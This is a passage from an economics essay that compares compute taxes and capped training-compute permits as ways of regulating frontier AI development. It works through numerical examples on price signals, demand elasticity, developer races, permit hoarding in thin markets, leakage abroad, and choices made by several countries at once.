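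But the price would not show whether demand had risen or supply had fallen. Suppose permits trade at $40 and a shortage of memory chips makes compute $10 a unit more expensive. Firms will then pay only $30 for a permit. A regulator that mistook the higher rental price for a boom and issued ten extra permits would push the permit price down to $20. The permit price would have been a better guide. Futures would therefore help most under a tax, or before a permit market exists, and even then the regulator would need to know how the supply of chips was changing.

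The contracts also wouldn't show the slopes in the Weitzman rule. A price is one point on a demand curve, so it doesn't show how much less compute firms would use at a higher price. The rental price of a chip also doesn't distinguish training from other uses, or track how much capability an hour of chip time produces as algorithms improve.

Even today's price of compute is uncertain. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data supplies CME's indices, said in a CME Group announcement (2026) that prices can "vary dramatically across providers, regions and contract structures". EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations would cost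 about $0.8 billion at the first price and $1 billion at the second. The actual cost would be higher, because chips never run at full speed for months.

### How strongly demand responds to price

Economists measure how use responds to price as an elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. The available estimates cover people and companies that use finished models, not the developers that train them.

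*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above one, using data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, calls overall demand inelastic, meaning an elasticity below one, though some very cheap models attracted so much extra use that total consumption rose. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes a value between 0.2 and 0.7 in its model of energy use. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes the elasticity exceeds one because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Since the last two values are assumptions, the four papers' figures vary more than the measured estimates do.

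For training, the elasticity determines how long a tax would delay a model of a given size. Suppose a 100 per cent tax doubles the price of compute and halves its use. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, developers reach any given amount later by

12 × ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 5.2 months.

With a constant elasticity *ε*, the delay is simply 5.2 × ε months.

| Elasticity | Fall in use when the price doubles | Delay |
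|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 38% | 3.6 months |
| 1 | 50% | 5.2 months |
| 1.5 | 65% | 7.8 months |

The delay happens only once, and training compute then grows fivefold a year again from a lower level. To hold growth to 2.5-fold a year with an elasticity of one, the tax would have to double the price every year. By the third year developers would be paying eight times the untaxed price, a tax of 700 per cent.

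While chips are scarce, a tax on all compute might not even achieve the first delay. The rental price of a B200 was about $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the chip costs its owner, say, $2 an hour to run, the owner would accept a much lower rent before letting it sit idle. A tax of $5 an hour would come mostly out of the owner's profit, and use would hardly change until companies started ordering fewer chips. A tax on training alone would work faster, because owners could switch their chips to serving customers.

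A low elasticity makes the demand curve steep, which favours the tax under the Weitzman rule. But the tax then has to be very high to make much difference, and a politician who wants a large cut in training compute may find it easier to write the cut into law as a cap. For surprises in algorithmic efficiency, the dividing line between the two policies was an elasticity of one. The best available estimate, which is not for training, is almost exactly one.

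### Why a race changes the response

Developers want compute both for what it lets them build and to avoid falling behind. Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 million, and customers abandon a model that is clearly worse than its rival. Each developer uses 25 units of compute, the most it can get, at $1 million a unit. If one used only 20, it would save $5 million and lose $50 million in sales. A 50 per cent tax raises each developer's compute bill to $37.5 million, which is still worth paying, so neither cuts back. If the tax rises above 100 per cent, at least one of them drops out completely, so a regulator could not use a tax to get a modest reduction.

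Both developers would gain from a limit of 15 units each. Their models would still be equally good, they would still split the market, and each would save $10 million. But neither would accept the limit alone, which is why a company can spend as fast as possible and also sincerely ask the government to slow everyone down.

The example leaves out how customers benefit from better models, and that benefit might be large. It also treats the developers as equals, but a developer that expected to win outright would resist a limit, and so would any developer whose main rival was in a country without a limit.

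Some evidence suggests that developers and their suppliers are not very sensitive to cost at the moment. PYMNTS calculated that five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, conceded that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but said that this was not the world they lived in. However, the companies could equally be spending this much because they expect very high returns, rather than because they are in a race.

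A race also makes the permit price a misleading measure of what more compute is worth to society. In the example, each developer would pay a great deal for its last ten units, although the two together gain nothing from them, because one developer's gain in market share is the other's loss. A regulator that relied on the price would issue too many permits.

### A market with a handful of traders

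A market in permits for the largest training runs would have far fewer participants than the EU carbon market, which covers roughly 9,000 power stations and factories. Zaklan's study of power producers alone included 385 firms. The US participants in a compute market would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and perhaps also Amazon and Microsoft. Spending on data centres is similarly concentrated. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) lists eight companies with plans worth about $973 billion in total, three-quarters of which comes from four of them. The list is only a rough guide to who would need permits, since some of the eight mostly rent their chips to others, and it omits OpenAI and Anthropic because they rent much of what they use.

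So few bidders would also bid low. For *n* identical firms and the 60 permits in the running example, Karp's bidding formula gives a price of

100 − 60(n − 1)/(n − 2).

Seven firms would pay $28, while a thousand would pay $39.94, almost the full competitive price. Banks and investment funds could join the market, as they have in Europe, and their competition would reduce this discount. But they would eventually have to sell their permits to the same few developers, since no one else could use them.

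In Hahn's example, a large buyer bought too few permits, to keep the price down. A developer might instead buy too many, to keep them from its competitors. Misiolek and Elder (1989) analysed this strategy in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, for a dominant firm that competes with other permit holders in its industry. A steelworks gains little from it in a carbon market, because most permits belong to power stations and cement plants, which don't sell steel. A developer could gain more from it in a compute market, where nearly everyone who needs a permit is a competitor.

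Suppose a large developer and a group of small ones each start with 30 permits, counting the group's permits together. Each side would pay $(100 − 2x) for one more permit when it is using x, so this split is efficient. Suppose also that each permit the small developers go without brings the large one an extra $30 of profit from customers who switch. The large developer then buys five more permits, although the last is worth only $30 to it for its own use, and the price rises from $40 to $50. If the extra profit were $140 per permit, the large developer would hold 55 permits, use 50 and leave five idle. The small developers would have the other five, and the price would be $90.

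Total use never exceeds the cap, and idle permits reduce total use further. The public therefore loses less from hoarding than small developers do, unless the danger grows with the size of the largest run, because the large developer's extra permits would then add to the danger by allowing a larger run.

### Auctions, holding limits and expiry dates

Regular auctions help small developers by letting them buy permits without asking a rival to sell. If permits were given out free based on past use, a new company might find that they were all held by competitors who would gain from its failure. But an auction does not stop a rich developer from outbidding everyone else, and its bids may include the profit it expects from shutting others out.

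A holding limit is more direct. If nobody may hold more than 35 of the 60 permits, the large developer in the example has to leave 25 for the others, and the price can't rise above $50. California's carbon market limits both what a company can buy at one auction and what it can hold. But the right limit is hard to choose when there are only seven traders. A 20 per cent limit might stop a developer with an unusually good idea from using it, but a 50 per cent limit would let two companies own the whole supply. The regulator would also have to count partners' permits together, because a permit held by an investor can serve the same purpose as one held by the developer. Amazon and Google, for example, both own stakes in Anthropic.

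Expiry dates make hoarding more expensive, because a company that wants to keep permits from its rivals has to buy a new set every year. The company may still hoard if the extra profit each year is large enough, and expiry dates bring back the risk of a shortage like the one in Los Angeles. The regulator could instead sell unlimited extra permits to anyone at a ceiling price. If that price were $45, nobody could make a rival pay more than $45 for a permit, but the total number of permits would no longer be fixed.

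A tax avoids the problem because any developer can use another unit by paying $40, and no competitor can buy that unit first. If the market is likely to have fewer than ten serious traders, this is a strong argument for a tax even when the slopes slightly favour a cap.

A tax can't prevent a company from hoarding the chips themselves, though. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, and Mint describes OpenAI as racing to lock up capacity. Long contracts like these may reflect expected need, but they leave less for others. A tax also doesn't make the market for AI services more competitive. If a developer with few rivals already sells less than a competitive industry would, a tax equal to the full harm may reduce use too much.

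### Compute that moves abroad

Training can move between countries more easily than steelmaking, because a developer can rent a data centre abroad and bring the finished model home as a file, without building a new plant or shipping heavy goods. A dangerous model trained abroad is as dangerous as one trained at home, and the foreign government may supervise it less closely. If much of the training would leave, the charge developers face at home should therefore be lower under either a national tax or a national cap, as in the steelworks example.

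Remote access makes this kind of leakage hard to stop with ordinary trade rules. American controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from using them remotely, as LaC News24 notes, and the administration moved to close that gap only in November.

A country with a large market could instead charge for the training compute behind every model sold to its residents, wherever the training took place, much as the EU now charges for the carbon emitted in making some imports. Developers could then not avoid the charge on models sold in that country by moving abroad. The charge would not cover models that a company uses only internally, and the regulator would have to trust compute measurements made abroad.

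Regulating the supply of chips may limit leakage more effectively. Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, so those governments could charge for chips or cap their number at the source, and the rule would apply wherever the chips were used. But the charge would cover all uses of a chip, not only training, and an owner would pay the same whether the chip ran constantly or sat idle. It would also miss every chip already sold, and Google expects its servers to last about six years. Owners of existing chips would profit, because new chips would cost more. Governments already impose export quotas and tariffs at this point in the supply chain, though for other purposes. The approach would become much less effective if China learned to make comparable chips in large numbers.

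### When each country chooses for itself

If no world regulator exists, each government must choose between a tax and a cap while others do the same. Torben Mideksa and Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, modelled this as a game between governments whose countries' pollution harms one another. They found that if each country's uncertainty is independent of the others', every government should apply the original Weitzman rule to its own firms' demand and the harm its own people suffer, whatever the other governments do.

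This is convenient for a government that has to act alone, but the result can be bad for the world. Suppose the steep case of the running example (b = 4, c = 1) is divided among three identical countries. Each suffers a third of the harm, so its marginal harm rises by about $1.33 with each extra unit used anywhere. Its firms make up only a third of the market, so the price they would pay for another unit falls by $3 with each unit they use. Because harm rises more slowly than that price falls, all three governments choose a tax. A single regulator would choose a cap, because the whole harm slope of 4 is steeper than the demand slope, which is 3 with separate national caps and 1 if permits could cross borders. Each government would also set its tax too low, because it would count only the harm to its own people.

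The assumption that demand shocks are independent is doubtful for compute, because new training methods spread quickly between countries and chip prices move everywhere at once. If the three countries share the same shock and two of them have taxes, use in those two rises when demand rises in the third. Harm and demand in the third country then rise together, so its government does better with a cap. If the other two have caps, their use stays fixed, and the third does better with a tax. With shared shocks, a government therefore has to consider what the others have chosen as well as its own slopes.
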